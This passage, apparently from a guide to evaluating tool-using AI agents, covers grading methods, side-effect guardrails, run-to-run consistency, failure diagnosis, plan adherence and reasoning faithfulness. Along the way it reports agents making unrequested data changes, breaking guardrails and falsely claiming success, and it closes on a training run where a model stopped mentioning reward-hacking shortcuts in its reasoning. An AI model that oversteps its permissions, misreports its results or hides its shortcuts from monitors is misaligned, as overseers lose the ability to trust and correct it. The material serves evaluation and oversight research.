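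Ye then turned the definitions into two stored queries, which are predefined parts much like Coelho and colleagues' predicates. The queries gave the right answer on all 176 hard tasks they covered but could not answer any of the others. A program, not an agent, chose the stored query and filled in its inputs, so this result shows only that the queries themselves were correct. When models wrote their own SQL for the same 176 tasks, GLM solved 60.8% and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 94.9%. For such questions, predefined parts could therefore help a weaker model a lot but a strong one only a little.

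Another 148 hard tasks used the same fee rules but asked for something more, such as the cheapest option or the effect of a change. Models given the definitions solved only 46% to 60% of these, and GPT-5.6 Sol did worse than Claude Sonnet 5. As in E-Bench, the models had more trouble deciding what to calculate than carrying out a familiar calculation.

### What a person can review

None of these experiments measured how well people find mistakes in each form, so a developer has to judge this by comparing the forms. A list of calls is the easiest to follow for someone who doesn't program, because every line contains the actual values. An analyst who sees `divide(2000, 250000)` can ask where the 250,000 came from. But a list of sixty calls is tiring to check, and the formula is spread over many lines.

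A program puts the formula in one place. The reviewer can see at once from `fraud_b / total_b` that the agent measured fraud by value, provided the variable names are accurate. The reviewer also needs to check a loop only once, however many schemes it covers. The Prolog query is about as short, and the reviewer can rely on predicates that someone has already checked, but few analysts can read Prolog.

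Programs are harder to approve when they change something. Suppose the payments company lets its agent issue refunds, and the agent writes this:

```python
for payment in find_suspicious_payments(year=2023):
    refund(payment["id"])
```

A reviewer can understand these two lines in seconds but can't tell whether they will issue three refunds or three thousand. With separate calls, the application could show each refund before making it. But the reviewer might then have to approve many calls, since some E-Bench tasks require more than 200 database changes.

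In Anthropic's system, every call inside a program still goes through the application, which can show it to a person or refuse it. But the program waits only about four minutes for each result, and Anthropic advises against using programs with functions that need immediate user feedback. If a developer runs the program in an environment where it can call the functions directly, the application may receive nothing between the approved code and the final output, so the developer has to log or block the inner calls separately. Freely written code can also do things nobody requested. In Ye's experiment, agents without rules on permitted operations submitted 166 statements that would have changed the data, although the tasks only required answering questions about it.

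The model also receives less information when a program runs. For example, it can detect an impossible fraud rate only if the program prints that rate. So for the card question, the program should print the four totals and both rates along with the answer. This adds only a few tokens and lets the analyst check the division.

For the refunds, the developer can let the program read and calculate but not change anything. The program would return a list of proposed refunds with amounts and reasons, and a person could remove any that look wrong. The application would then issue the refunds on the approved list without running the search again, because a second search could return different payments.

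## Checking the result and finding the stage that failed

An agent can answer the card question wrongly without producing an error message. Anyone who builds or judges such an agent has to check the result and, if it is wrong, find out whether the mistake lies in the plan, the choice of function, the arguments or the way the agent combined the results.

### Four ways to judge a run

Suppose the analyst also wants the agent to save the worst scheme's name in the company's annual fraud report, which already has an entry for 2022. An evaluator can compare the agent's reply with the right answer, B. In end-state grading, the evaluator instead checks that the report now has an entry for 2023 with the value B. A stricter evaluator can compare the agent's calls with a reference trajectory, a sequence of calls known to work. In evidence grading, the evaluator checks whether the agent obtained the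 facts it needed, here the handbook's definition and the four totals, regardless of which calls it used to get them.

| What the agent does | Reply | End state | Reference trajectory | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the six steps, saves B and replies B | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Compares only the fraudulent values, saves B and replies B | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Reads the handbook, gets the totals with its own program, saves B and replies B | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
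| Follows the six steps, saves B and replies B, but also overwrites the 2022 entry | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Follows the six steps and saves B, but replies A | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |

Only the first and third runs should pass, and none of the four methods gets all five verdicts right. Comparing calls against the reference trajectory catches the overwritten entry, but only because this method rejects every call that isn't on the reference list, including harmless ones.

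An evaluator can also combine the methods. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) has a separate list of checks for each of 555 tasks in customer support, retail, travel and similar fields, and a run passes only if it meets every check. The checks can cover the reply, the calls and their arguments, the order of the calls, the final records and anything the agent must not do. In one run, an agent submitted a $15.50 purchase twice. Its reply was acceptable and it had made the required calls in the right order, but the customer's loyalty balance came to 310 points instead of 155. Only the check on the final records caught the duplicate. Across 16 systems, 650 runs gave an acceptable reply but failed another check.

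### Unwanted side effects

The end-state check in the table missed the overwritten entry because it looked only for the new one. *AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026) addresses this problem with negative assertions, which check that something did not happen. Shepard and Salimans work at Zapier, which makes software that connects business applications. Their benchmark simulates 47 applications with about 500 functions, and the agent has to search for the functions it needs. The grader inspects the final records, ignores the agent's reply and gives no partial credit.

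Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* includes a worked example in which the agent has to mark a €120,000 deal with Meridian Corp as won and notify the right team. Two other deals have almost the same name. A spreadsheet holds an old exchange rate of 1.10 and a newer one of 1.30, and the rule about whom to notify is in an email that the agent has to find. Three checks confirm that the agent updated the right deal and sent two emails with the value $156,000. Three more confirm that three other teams received no such email. An agent would fail if it used the old exchange rate and wrote $132,000, or if it emailed everybody to be safe.

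Artificial Analysis separately scores the private AutomationBench tasks on objectives, which the agent has to achieve, and guardrails, which are conditions that hold at the start and must still hold at the end. Its *Announcing AutomationBench-AA* (2026) reports that in July every model tested broke some guardrails, from 0.46 per task for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 1.26 for Qwen3.7 Plus. In the late-November results on Artificial Analysis' *AutomationBench-AA*, Gemini 4 Neon completed 94% of the objectives but scored 79.3% once guardrail violations counted against it.

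A low number of violations doesn't by itself show that an agent did its task well. In the same results, Gemma 3 27B, a much weaker model, averaged 0.00 violations per task, probably because an agent that changes very little has few chances to break anything. In the tests by Banerjee and colleagues, 91.2% of runs on tasks with explicit prohibitions respected all the prohibitions, but only 66.8% of all these runs also did everything else the task required.

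Negative assertions cover only the side effects that someone thought to list. Comparing all the records before and after a run is more thorough, and Banerjee and colleagues acknowledge that two other benchmarks, AppWorld and STATE-Bench, protect unrelated records more broadly than theirs does. Even a full comparison can't detect that an agent looked up the wrong customer's details, because reading a record doesn't change it, so finding that error requires checking the agent's function calls.

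### Evidence gathered on the way

*Beyond Task Success* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) presents the most detailed evidence grading so far. Its benchmark, TAE-Bench, has 191 tasks, such as checking expense claims against photographed receipts. Several people solved each task independently. The researchers merged the facts, rules and intermediate results they used into an evidence graph, and wrote a program to detect each item in the output of a call. A separate program checks the final result.

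The grading program credits calls as follows:

1. A call earns credit if it succeeds and produces an item of evidence that no earlier call had produced.
2. An earlier call also earns credit if the agent used its output to obtain that evidence, for example by cropping an image before reading it.
3. Repeated calls, failed calls and calls that contribute nothing earn no credit.

The effective interaction rate is the share of calls that get credit. Suppose an agent working on the card question lists the files, opens the handbook, calls `sum_payments` four times, opens the handbook again and makes one call that fails. The first handbook lookup and the four sums get direct credit. Listing the files also gets credit because the agent used the list to find the handbook. The second lookup and the failed call get none, so the rate is 6/8, or 75%.

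Models that solve the same number of tasks can differ greatly on this measure. GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3.1-Pro each solved 28 of the 43 tasks that required working out a strategy. Astra averaged 26.2 calls per task with an effective interaction rate of 52.4%, while Kimi averaged 62.4 calls with a rate of 33.9%. On one task that both GPT-6.1 Sol and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved, two of Sol's three steps produced new evidence, compared with two of DeepSeek's fifteen.

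A low rate does not prove that the agent wasted its time. Reading a blurred receipt twice can be sensible, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their graphs may leave out useful exploration. They calculate the rate only for successful runs, so it can't directly explain failures.

An agent can also obtain evidence and then fail to use it. In a geometry task, Kimi-K3 worked out from the picture that only one shortest route existed, then submitted a shape with 2,002 shortest routes. An agent that reads the definition in the handbook but still counts payments would also earn credit for finding the definition.

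*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) checks the link between evidence and result more strictly. In nearly every task, a simulated service returns a distinctive value only if the agent takes the correct path, and wrong paths return different values. The distinctive value has to appear in the agent's workspace, and a program traces it back to the response it should have come from. This stops an agent from passing with a guess or a leaked answer. In the card question, an evaluator could change scheme B's total to €50,037 and check whether that number reaches the division.

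### One success and several in a row

A single run also can't show whether the agent would succeed again. Banerjee and colleagues ran each of their tasks three times. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best of the 16 systems, had an average success rate of 85.53%, but it solved only 78.20% of the tasks all three times. If every task had an 85.53% chance of success on each run, the model would have solved about 63% of them all three times, so most of the failures came from tasks that were consistently hard for the model. Other failures varied between rounds. The model solved 480 tasks in the second round and 480 in the third, but 15 of the tasks it solved in each round were ones it failed in the other.

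Wan and colleagues gave 19 models five attempts at each task. The share of tasks solved at least once ranged only from 85.4% to 92.3%, but the share solved all five times ranged from 42.2% to 86.1%. A developer who looks only at the best of several attempts would find the models almost equal, although some are far less dependable. This matters because an agent that has sent a wrong email can't discard the attempt and try again. The Pass^3 results in E-Bench showed the same inconsistency.

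In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) examined what changes between runs. Six models attempted 19 office tasks ten times each, for 1,140 runs. To compare two runs, Yagubyan counted the function names that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one sequence into the other, divided this count by the length of the longer sequence, and subtracted the result from 1. Suppose one run on the card question looks up the definition and then makes six other calls, while another makes the same six calls without the lookup. Their similarity is 1 − 1/7, or 0.86, which looks high because the runs differ in the step that matters most.

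The average similarity was 0.87 for the sequence of functions and 0.69 for the arguments. Where the models chose functions most consistently, they completed the task correctly 90.2% of the time, compared with 61.2% where they were least consistent. Consistency in the arguments had no clear relation to success.

This last result probably doesn't apply to tasks like the card question. Many of the differences in Yagubyan's tasks were harmless, such as a search for "Alice" instead of "alice", whereas changing 2023 to 2022 changes the answer. Yagubyan also found that 60% of the first differences between runs appeared in the first two steps, which is less striking given that even the hard tasks took only three calls on average. All the models are old by now, and the newest is Claude Sonnet 4.

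Vague requests made the runs differ more. The similarity of the arguments fell from 0.72 for clearly specified tasks to 0.52 for vague ones, so a developer whose agent behaves differently from run to run should check the wording of the request as well as the model. Consistent behaviour doesn't prove that an agent is right, though, because it can repeat the same mistake in every run.

### Long chains and unfamiliar combinations

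Each APIFlow-Bench task starts with a fault, such as an expired login, and an accurate error message. The agent has to repair the fault and finish the job. Wan and colleagues wrote 241 subtasks and joined them into 226 chains of up to 20 in the same simulated environment.

The models succeeded 92.9% of the time on single subtasks and 60.9% of the time on chains of 20. Part of this decline may come from flaws in the benchmark, because no model solved 18 of the chains. In those chains, the grader checks intermediate steps that the instruction doesn't mention, although a reference solution does pass. Excluding the unsolved chains raises the success rate at 20 subtasks to 74.4%.

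The next table gives success rates for some of the abilities tested, averaged over all models and chain lengths.

| Main ability the task requires | All tasks | Without the unsolved chains |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting a request that the service rejected | 88.9% | 92.0% |
| Waiting and retrying after an error | 84.6% | 89.3% |
| Renewing an expired login | 80.7% | 86.1% |
| Choosing among similar options | 76.1% | 80.5% |

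Models were better at handling errors than at choosing between similar options, perhaps because an error message often suggests a fix, while a wrong choice may raise no error.

Chains of 20 subtasks succeeded 74.4% of the time, far above the 41.4% obtained by multiplying the success rates of the individual subtasks, so failures did not compound as the qⁿ formula predicts. Wan and colleagues offer two explanations. A model that succeeds at the early subtasks in an environment tends to succeed at the later ones, so failures are not independent. The grader also checks only the last subtask and the earlier steps it depends on. Successful runs on these chains took a median of 14 calls, fewer than one per subtask.

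The failed runs also show that a correct end state isn't always enough. Of the 219 failures on chains of 20, again excluding the unsolved ones, 169 left all the records correct but had a wrong value or a missing field in the final answer. Almost all of these came from two of the simulated environments, so the proportion may be very different elsewhere. In just seven of the 219 runs, the agent asked for clarification or reported that it was stuck.

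A high score can also reflect tasks that resemble each other too closely. Keren, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *A Matter of TASTE*, wanted customer-service tasks that required more varied combinations of functions than those in τ²-Bench, a successor to τ-bench. People usually write such tasks by inventing a story and then working out the calls. TASTE works in the opposite direction:

1. A small statistical model proposes sequences of functions, and a language model judges whether a realistic request could require them.
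2. A program groups similar sequences and picks a typical one from each group.
3. A language model writes a request and the database records to go with each sequence.
4. An agent with incomplete hints has to solve the task, which confirms that a solution exists.
5. Another model makes the task harder, for example by making the customer less cooperative or adding a fully booked flight on the right route.

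Gemini 3 Flash had nearly reached the top of the original benchmark. The table shows how it did when GPT-5.2 played the customer.

| | Original tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Airline, Pass@1 | 82% | 56% |
| Airline, Pass^3 | 68% | 28% |
| Retail, Pass@1 | 87% | 55% |
| Telecoms, Pass@1 | 94% | 61% |

The abstract gives 0.28 as the bottom of the model's new range but doesn't label it as a Pass^3 score. The model's lowest Pass@1 was 34%, on airline tasks with a different simulated customer, down from 72% on the original tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell much less, from 72% to 64% on those airline tasks and from 81% to 72% in telecoms.

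These drops reflect more than the new combinations. In a separate comparison with two agents, the last stage of TASTE, which adds awkward customers and misleading records, lowered success rates by 36% to 55% relative to the plain versions of the same tasks. Those additions therefore explain much of the drops. Keren and colleagues examined the 15 new tasks that no model solved and found all of them valid, so broken tasks are an unlikely explanation.

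### Replacing one part of the agent

None of these scores identifies the stage that limits an agent. Cao and Liu (2026), in *PSE*, tested this directly by putting a weaker model in charge of one stage at a time. Their experiment used the 600 public AutomationBench tasks and divided each turn of the agent's loop into three decisions:

1. Planning decides whether to search for functions, act or finish.
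2. Selection chooses the function to call.
3. Execution fills in its arguments.

Cao and Liu first had Claude Opus 5.5 make all three decisions. They then gave one of the decisions to a weaker model from the Claude Haiku family, kept Opus for the other two, and measured how many tasks still ended in the correct state.

| Decisions made by the weaker model | Success rate in the results table | Loss |
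|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | |
| Planning | 0.19 | 14 points |
| Filling in arguments | 0.23 | 10 points |
| Selection | 0.26 | 7 points |
| All three | 0.14 | 19 points |

The text of the paper's 30 November version gives different success rates: 0.29 instead of 0.33 for Opus alone, 0.15 instead of 0.19 with weaker planning, and 0.05 instead of 0.14 for Haiku alone. Weaker planning lowers the rate by 14 percentage points either way, so this doesn't overturn the main finding, but it makes the exact rates unreliable.

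The order of the other two stages is less certain. Each task ran only once per condition. With 600 tasks, the difference between two success rates of about 0.25 has a margin of error of nearly five points if the samples are independent. Selection and argument-filling differ by three points, and argument-filling and planning differ by four. Every condition used the same tasks, which should narrow the margin somewhat. Shepard and Salimans report that repeating a whole test usually changes a model's score by no more than a point. So the order would probably hold if the same 600 tasks were rerun, but it could change on a different set.

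The losses also overlap. They add up to 31 points, but the loss from handing over all three decisions together is only 19. A run with both a bad plan and bad arguments fails only once, so the figures don't divide the failures into separate shares.

In this design, a planning mistake can also be harder to recover from than a wrong argument. If the weaker model fills in a date wrongly, the service may return an error and Opus can decide to try again, but if the weaker model is planning and ends the run too early, Opus can't repair anything. Some of the planning loss may therefore come from the planner's ability to end the run, which matters less in an agent that has to pass a check before stopping.

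### What the planning result means

"Planning" in this experiment is narrower than decomposition. The planner repeatedly decides what kind of action to take next, but it doesn't have to list the steps of a request or record which steps depend on others. An agent that never looks for the handbook would fail at both planning and decomposition, but the experiment has no exact counterpart to an agent that draws a faulty dependency graph before its first call.

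The definition does fit the failures Shepard and Salimans describe, because in each case the agent acted or finished when it should have kept searching. Agents often gave up when a simple search found nothing, or assumed that information was in the customer database when it was in a spreadsheet. They also handled only some of the emails on a list and then stopped as if they had handled them all.

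In Cao and Liu's other main result, success rose to 0.55 when they added instructions about how work proceeds in each field, such as sales or finance. They conclude that good planning depends on knowing these workflows, which is plausible because the handbook plays the same role in the card question. But the instructions came with a library of the functions the tasks needed, which the researchers had built from the same 600 tasks they used for testing. The agent therefore had fewer functions to search through, and the library already fitted the test.

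Two earlier experiments by Shepard and Salimans help to separate these effects. They gave Gemini 3.1 Pro a catalogue of Zapier's own functions, and it solved 12.8% of the tasks. When they cut the catalogue to the functions each task required, it solved 14.3%. The same change raised Claude Haiku 4.5's score from 2.0% to 3.8%. Removing irrelevant functions therefore helped very little.

In the other experiment, written hints told the model which functions to call and gave clues about the arguments, though not their values. Even small models such as Haiku then solved about 80% to 100% of the tasks. So knowing how to use the functions seems to matter much more than having a short list to choose from. This supports Cao and Liu's reading but doesn't prove it, because the hints helped with selection and arguments as well as planning.

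The experiment also covers only one pair of models, both from the same company. Models with almost equal scores may have different weaknesses. In April 2026, Opus 4.7 led AutomationBench with 9.9%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro came next with 9.6%, yet Gemini failed 71% of the tasks that Opus solved. Scores have risen quickly since then. In early December, according to Zapier's leaderboard, the best score on the private tasks was 68% in marketing and operations, and 43% in human resources, the hardest of the six fields. An agent that scores 68% may fail for different reasons than one that scores 33%.

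### An order for diagnosis

A developer with a single failing agent can adapt Cao and Liu's method by repairing one stage at a time instead of weakening it. The order below starts with the checks that take the least work.

1. **Test the grader.** Wan and colleagues required that a run in which the agent does nothing fail, that a reference solution pass, and that the same solution fail once they had corrupted the evidence for it. A reviewer still found six ways to fool their finished grader, so it is worth trying to cheat as well.
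2. **Compare the reply with the records.** If the saved entry is right and the reply is wrong, the fault lies in the final answer. If both are right, look for changes that nobody requested. Don't rely on the agent's own report, because in the April tests the models declared success in 72% to 91% of the runs they failed.
3. **Repeat the request.** Five runs are enough to distinguish an agent that always answers A from one that does so occasionally. If the answers vary, put a right run next to a wrong one and find the first call that differs in a way that matters.
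4. **Find the first thing that went wrong.** Read the trajectory from the start and note the earliest fact that is missing or mistaken. Later errors may only be consequences. A program can do some of this work, like the one Maekawa and colleagues used to separate missing values from wrong ones.
5. **Supply the correct version of that one thing and run the request again.** If the answer becomes right, the diagnosis was probably correct.

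For the card question, the fourth and fifth steps could look like this:

| First thing wrong in the trajectory | Stage | What to supply |
|---|---|---|
| The agent never looked up the definition | Decomposition | A plan that starts with the handbook |
| It read the definition but called `fraud_rate_by_count` | Selection | The name of the right function |
| It called `sum_payments` for 2022 | Arguments | The correct year |
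| It had all four totals but divided by the wrong one | Composition | The formula, with each total labelled |
| It calculated 1% and 4% but replied A | Final answer | The two rates and the question |

If the agent's plan included the handbook and the agent skipped it, the trouble is plan adherence, and a better plan may not help.

A hint for one stage can easily reveal part of another. The instruction "Add up the value of fraudulent payments" corrects the plan, but it also indicates which function to use. A developer who wants to test only the plan should tell the agent to read the handbook and let it find out that value matters.

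One correct answer after a repair is weak evidence that the repair worked if the agent was already right half the time. If the repair had changed nothing, the agent would get five in a row right only about 3% of the time. The developer should also try other years and schemes, along with a question that needs the opposite treatment. For example, an agent that has learned to measure fraud by value should still count payments when the analyst asks how many were fraudulent.

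## Checking whether the stated plan explains what the agent did

An agent that answers B to the card question may also show the analyst its six steps, from reading the handbook to comparing the two rates. Someone who calls this solution interpretable may mean that a person can read the steps, that the agent's actions follow them, or that the steps are the real reason for the answer. In each run below, the agent shows the same six steps and answers B.

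| What the agent does | A person can read the steps | The actions follow the steps | The steps are the reason for the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carries out the steps and takes its answer from the result | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Skips the handbook and guesses that value matters | Yes | No | No |
| Carries out the steps, but would have answered B anyway because the analyst suggested it | Yes | Yes | No |

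The analyst can compare the stated steps with the function calls to discover that the agent skipped the handbook. The effect of the suggestion does not appear in the calls, so the analyst has to run an experiment to find it.

### Making a long run readable

Agents now work for hours or days and leave long, untidy trajectories that are harder to read than six steps or a short program. *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents a set of labels for these trajectories, with 10 main actions, such as planning, retrieval and evaluating, and 120 detailed categories. A language model marks the passages in each turn that indicate a kind of behaviour, labels them, and summarises each stretch of the run. In one bug-fixing run, the labels identify the turns where the agent confirmed the bug, tried another approach and found the cause.

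Two of the researchers independently labelled 20 new sentences. Their agreement on the main actions, measured by kappa, was 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. A language model's agreement with one of them was 0.74. The sentences came from research papers that describe agents, and are probably tidier than real trajectories. The labels also only address whether a person can read the run, so a passage labelled "planning" shows that the model wrote a plan but doesn't show whether the model followed it.

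### Whether agents keep to the plans they declare

Plan adherence is how far an agent's actions carry out the plan it stated or was given. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, from September 2026, measures it for the models DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B. The tasks came from ALFWorld's simulated household, the websites of WebArena and Mind2Web, and the real software bugs in SWE-bench Verified. For each task, the model declared one of four planning modes: predefined (following a full plan without changing it), sequential (revising the plan after each step), hierarchical (delegating subgoals to workers) or search (carrying out several plans and having a judge model pick the best run).

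The model then wrote a plan, and an ordinary ReAct agent received it as text. A program checked whether the agent's actions matched all the steps in the declared order, ignoring extra actions in between. According to the abstract, only 22% to 45% of runs on three of the benchmarks kept the declared structure. In the results table, the figure for Gemma on SWE-bench Verified is even lower, at 12%, and the figures for WebArena, the fourth benchmark, range from 42% to 68%.

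Agents were less likely to keep the structure of longer plans. On ALFWorld, they kept it for 37% to 50% of plans with four or five steps, 5% to 21% of those with six or seven, and almost none of the longer ones. Some decline is inevitable, because a plan counts as failed if the agent misses even one step. DeepSeek's 37% on the shorter plans corresponds to about 80% per step. At that rate, it would keep the structure of 23% of plans with six or seven steps. It actually kept 21%, so length alone can explain its decline. The rates for Qwen and Gemma fell much further than the same calculation predicts.

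The exact percentages are uncertain because people also disagree about whether a run followed its plan. On 100 ALFWorld runs, two human annotators had a kappa agreement of only 0.35 with each other, and the program's agreement with them was 0.31 and 0.34.

### Making the software enforce the plan

The researchers also built a separate executor for each mode, so that software controlled the order of the steps. The table shows DeepSeek's success rates.

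| How the agent worked | ALFWorld | SWE-bench Verified | WebArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct without a plan | 44.0% | 38.4% | 45.5% |
| ReAct with the plan as text | 48.0% | 36.0% | 47.2% |
| Enforced, predefined | 55.6% | 37.2% | 37.2% |
| Enforced, sequential | 63.3% | 39.5% | 38.9% |
| Enforced, hierarchical | 84.0% | 44.2% | 53.7% |
| Enforced, search | 91.8% | 40.0% | 58.0% |
| Enforced, mode chosen by the model | 72.1% | 41.5% | 46.0% |

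*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* reports as its main result that success on ALFWorld rose from 48% with ReAct to 92% with the best enforced mode, and on SWE-bench Verified from 36% to 44%. The researchers could identify the best mode only after trying all four.

Most of this gain probably doesn't come from following a plan more closely. The predefined mode, the purest case of following a plan, raised success by 8 points on ALFWorld and 1 point on SWE-bench Verified but lowered it by 10 points on WebArena. The larger gains came from dividing the work among workers or trying several plans. Search uses more computation, but that explains only part of its lead. When ReAct got three attempts and the same judge, search still scored 12 to 38 points higher on ALFWorld, depending on the model.

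The enforced runs also don't show whether models have become better at keeping to a plan, because the executor maintains the declared structure by handing out the steps in order. An agent may still not finish them. Within the limit on actions, agents completed every step of a predefined plan in 54% to 73% of ALFWorld tasks, and every step of a hierarchical plan in 30% to 41%.

Models were poor at choosing a mode. Their own choice did worse than the best fixed mode in 11 of the 12 model-benchmark combinations. The exception, which the paper's text leaves out, was Gemma on WebArena, where the model's own choice scored 43.2% and the best fixed mode scored 37.8%. When the researchers shuffled each model's choices among the tasks, the expected success rate hardly changed. The models seem to prefer certain modes regardless of the task, so a declared mode gives a reader little information about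 the task.

An analyst who approves a plan because it looks sensible has also learned little about whether the agent will succeed. A judge model rated the ALFWorld plans from 0 to 3, and the correlation between a plan's rating and the run's success never exceeded 0.18. However, most average ratings were above 2.4, which left little variation to correlate.

### A formula for adherence

Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, examined 21,120 runs in which agents tried to fix software bugs. The standard plan had four phases: navigate to the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a test, patch the code and validate the patch. A program assigned each action to a phase, and the researchers calculated

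compliance = (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3).

Coverage is the share of planned phases that the agent performed at least once. Order is the size of the largest set of planned phases whose first occurrences follow the plan's order, divided by the number of planned phases. Fidelity is the number of planned phases divided by the number of different phases that were planned or performed, so it falls when the agent performs phases that weren't in the plan.

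In one run, the agent began reproducing the bug at action 1, navigating at action 5, patching at action 8 and validating at action 10. All four phases appear, and three are in the right order, so compliance is (1 × 0.75 × 1)^(1/3) = 0.91, even though the patch didn't work. In another failed run, the agent went straight from navigating to patching and submitted the patch untested. Its coverage and order are both 0.5, which still gives a compliance of 0.63. An agent that did all four phases in reverse order would also score 0.63.

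The formula would be just as lenient with the card question if each of the six steps counted as a phase.

| What the agent does | Compliance | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Never opens the handbook and counts payments | 0.89 | A |
| Counts payments and opens the handbook only at the end | 0.94 | A |
| Reads the handbook first but counts payments anyway | 1.00 | A |

The last agent gets a perfect score because the formula uses the type of each action, not its content. This also makes the score easy to calculate reliably. Two researchers labelled 320 actions by hand, and their agreement with each other and with the program was 0.99. Assigning one action to a phase is much easier than deciding whether a whole run followed its plan.

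### What happens when the plan changes

Liu and colleagues tested four models from 2025 under eight plan settings. The table compares success under the standard plan with success under the other seven settings.

| Plan the agent received | Effect on success |
|---|---|
| None | Lower for all four models, but only slightly for GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small |
| Standard plan without reproducing the bug | Lower for all four |
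| Standard plan without validation | Much lower for GPT-5 mini, slightly lower for DeepSeek-V3 |
| Standard plan with existing tests run at the start and end | Slightly lower for GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small, lower still for the DeepSeek models |
| Standard plan with a summary at the end | Little change, except for DeepSeek-R1 |
| Patching before reproducing the bug | Little change for DeepSeek-V3, lower for GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small |
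| Standard plan repeated every five steps | Higher for all four |

The researchers conclude that a poor plan is worse than no plan. One reason is that a plan can keep a model from taking useful steps it would otherwise take. GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small reproduced the bug more consistently with no plan than with a plan that left out only the reproduction phase. The evidence from DeepSeek-R1 is weaker because, without that phase in its plan, it wrote badly formatted function calls in 349 of 497 runs, so many of its failures had little to do with planning.

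The reminders improved success for every model but raised compliance only for DeepSeek-V3. For the other three, the benefit must have come from something the score doesn't measure, such as less time spent in irrelevant folders.

Successful runs had significantly higher compliance than failed runs for Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1, but not for the other two models. For GPT-5 mini, compliance was slightly higher in failed runs, because the model often skipped reproducing the bug on easy problems and followed the plan more closely on hard ones. A developer who compares compliance between successful and failed runs therefore has to account for task difficulty.

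### Model judges of adherence

A language model can judge what an action contained as well as its type. *What is Your Agent's GPA?* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses separate judges for different aspects of a run, such as plan quality, function choice and plan adherence. GPA stands for goal, plan and action. The adherence judge receives the trajectory, a definition of adherence, a description of the agent and one or two examples marked by people. It compares the actions with each planned step and gives a score from 0 to 3. If the agent revised its plan, the judge uses the revised steps.

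On 59 research tasks, the judge agreed with the human annotator 86.4% of the time, with a kappa of 0.77, when the researchers merged the two middle scores. This is far better than the agreement on the ALFWorld runs, but the comparison isn't fair because the ALFWorld annotators had to decide whether an agent had kept the order of an entire plan, while a score from 0 to 3 allows for partial adherence.

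The judge was less precise about individual mistakes. The published rates imply that it caught 58 of the 65 adherence errors people identified, but also flagged 53 errors people attributed to other causes. A flag is therefore better evidence that something went wrong than that the agent departed from its plan. Jia and colleagues recommend using the judge where a person will review the flags.

An adherence judge also needs a plan to compare with the actions. Jia and colleagues left this judge out of their tests on a coding agent and a commercial data agent because neither agent's trajectory included its plan.

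### Whether the steps are the real reason

Checks of adherence can't detect an agent that carries out every step but takes its answer from somewhere else. Stated reasoning is faithful if it reflects the process that produced the answer. Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, tested whether dividing a question makes a model's reasoning more faithful. They used one early Claude model and 1,200 multiple-choice questions, and compared three methods:

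- **Chain of thought:** the model reasons step by step and then answers.
- **Chain-of-thought decomposition:** the model writes and answers subquestions, all in one context.
- **Factored decomposition:** the model answers each subquestion in a separate context without seeing the original question, then combines the answers.

Researchers tested whether a model's stated reasoning was faithful to how it reached its answer. They cut the reasoning short or inserted mistakes, then checked whether the final answer changed. If it stayed the same, the model had probably not relied on those steps. They also added misleading hints to the prompt, such as a wrong answer suggested by the user, and measured how much accuracy fell.

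| | Chain of thought | Chain-of-thought decomposition | Factored decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Sensitivity to cutting the reasoning short | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Sensitivity to planted mistakes | 9.6 | 28.7 | 33.6 |
| Change in accuracy with misleading hints | −11.3 points | −16.0 points | −3.6 points |

Writing subquestions in one context made the answers depend more on the steps, but it also made the misleading hints more harmful. Answering the subquestions in separate contexts, called factored decomposition, increased that dependence and made the hints less harmful. In the card question, suppose the analyst adds, "I expect it's A." A model that sees this remark may decide to count payments and then write a justification, but the remark can't influence a model that receives only "How does the handbook define the fraud rate?" However, factored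 decomposition was 4.2 points less accurate than chain of thought, probably because each context lacks information that could help.

These results come from a 2023 model that called no functions. The test with planted mistakes is also harder to interpret with stronger models. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, planted errors in the mathematical reasoning of 13 models. Arithmetic errors reduced the accuracy of small models by 50% to 60%, but affected larger models much less. A large model may have noticed and corrected the error, as a user would want, or it may have worked out the answer without using the written steps, and the final answer is the same either way.

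Function calls make some reasons easier to test. A developer can give the agent a copy of the handbook that defines the fraud rate as the share of payments. An agent that relies on the handbook should then answer A, at 2%. If it still answers B, its statement that it used the handbook's measure doesn't explain its answer. The developer can also run the original request with and without the analyst's remark. Each version needs several runs because answers can vary by chance. These tests can confirm or rule out a suspected influence, but they won't reveal one nobody thought to test.

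### Penalising what a model writes

Training can make written reasoning less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts that were cases of reward hacking accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning too.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During the run, terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone judging the model by its reasoning alone would have thought its behaviour was improving.

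This was one small run, and the model was not part of any product. But in a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. Dragan and Popa use the result to illustrate why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

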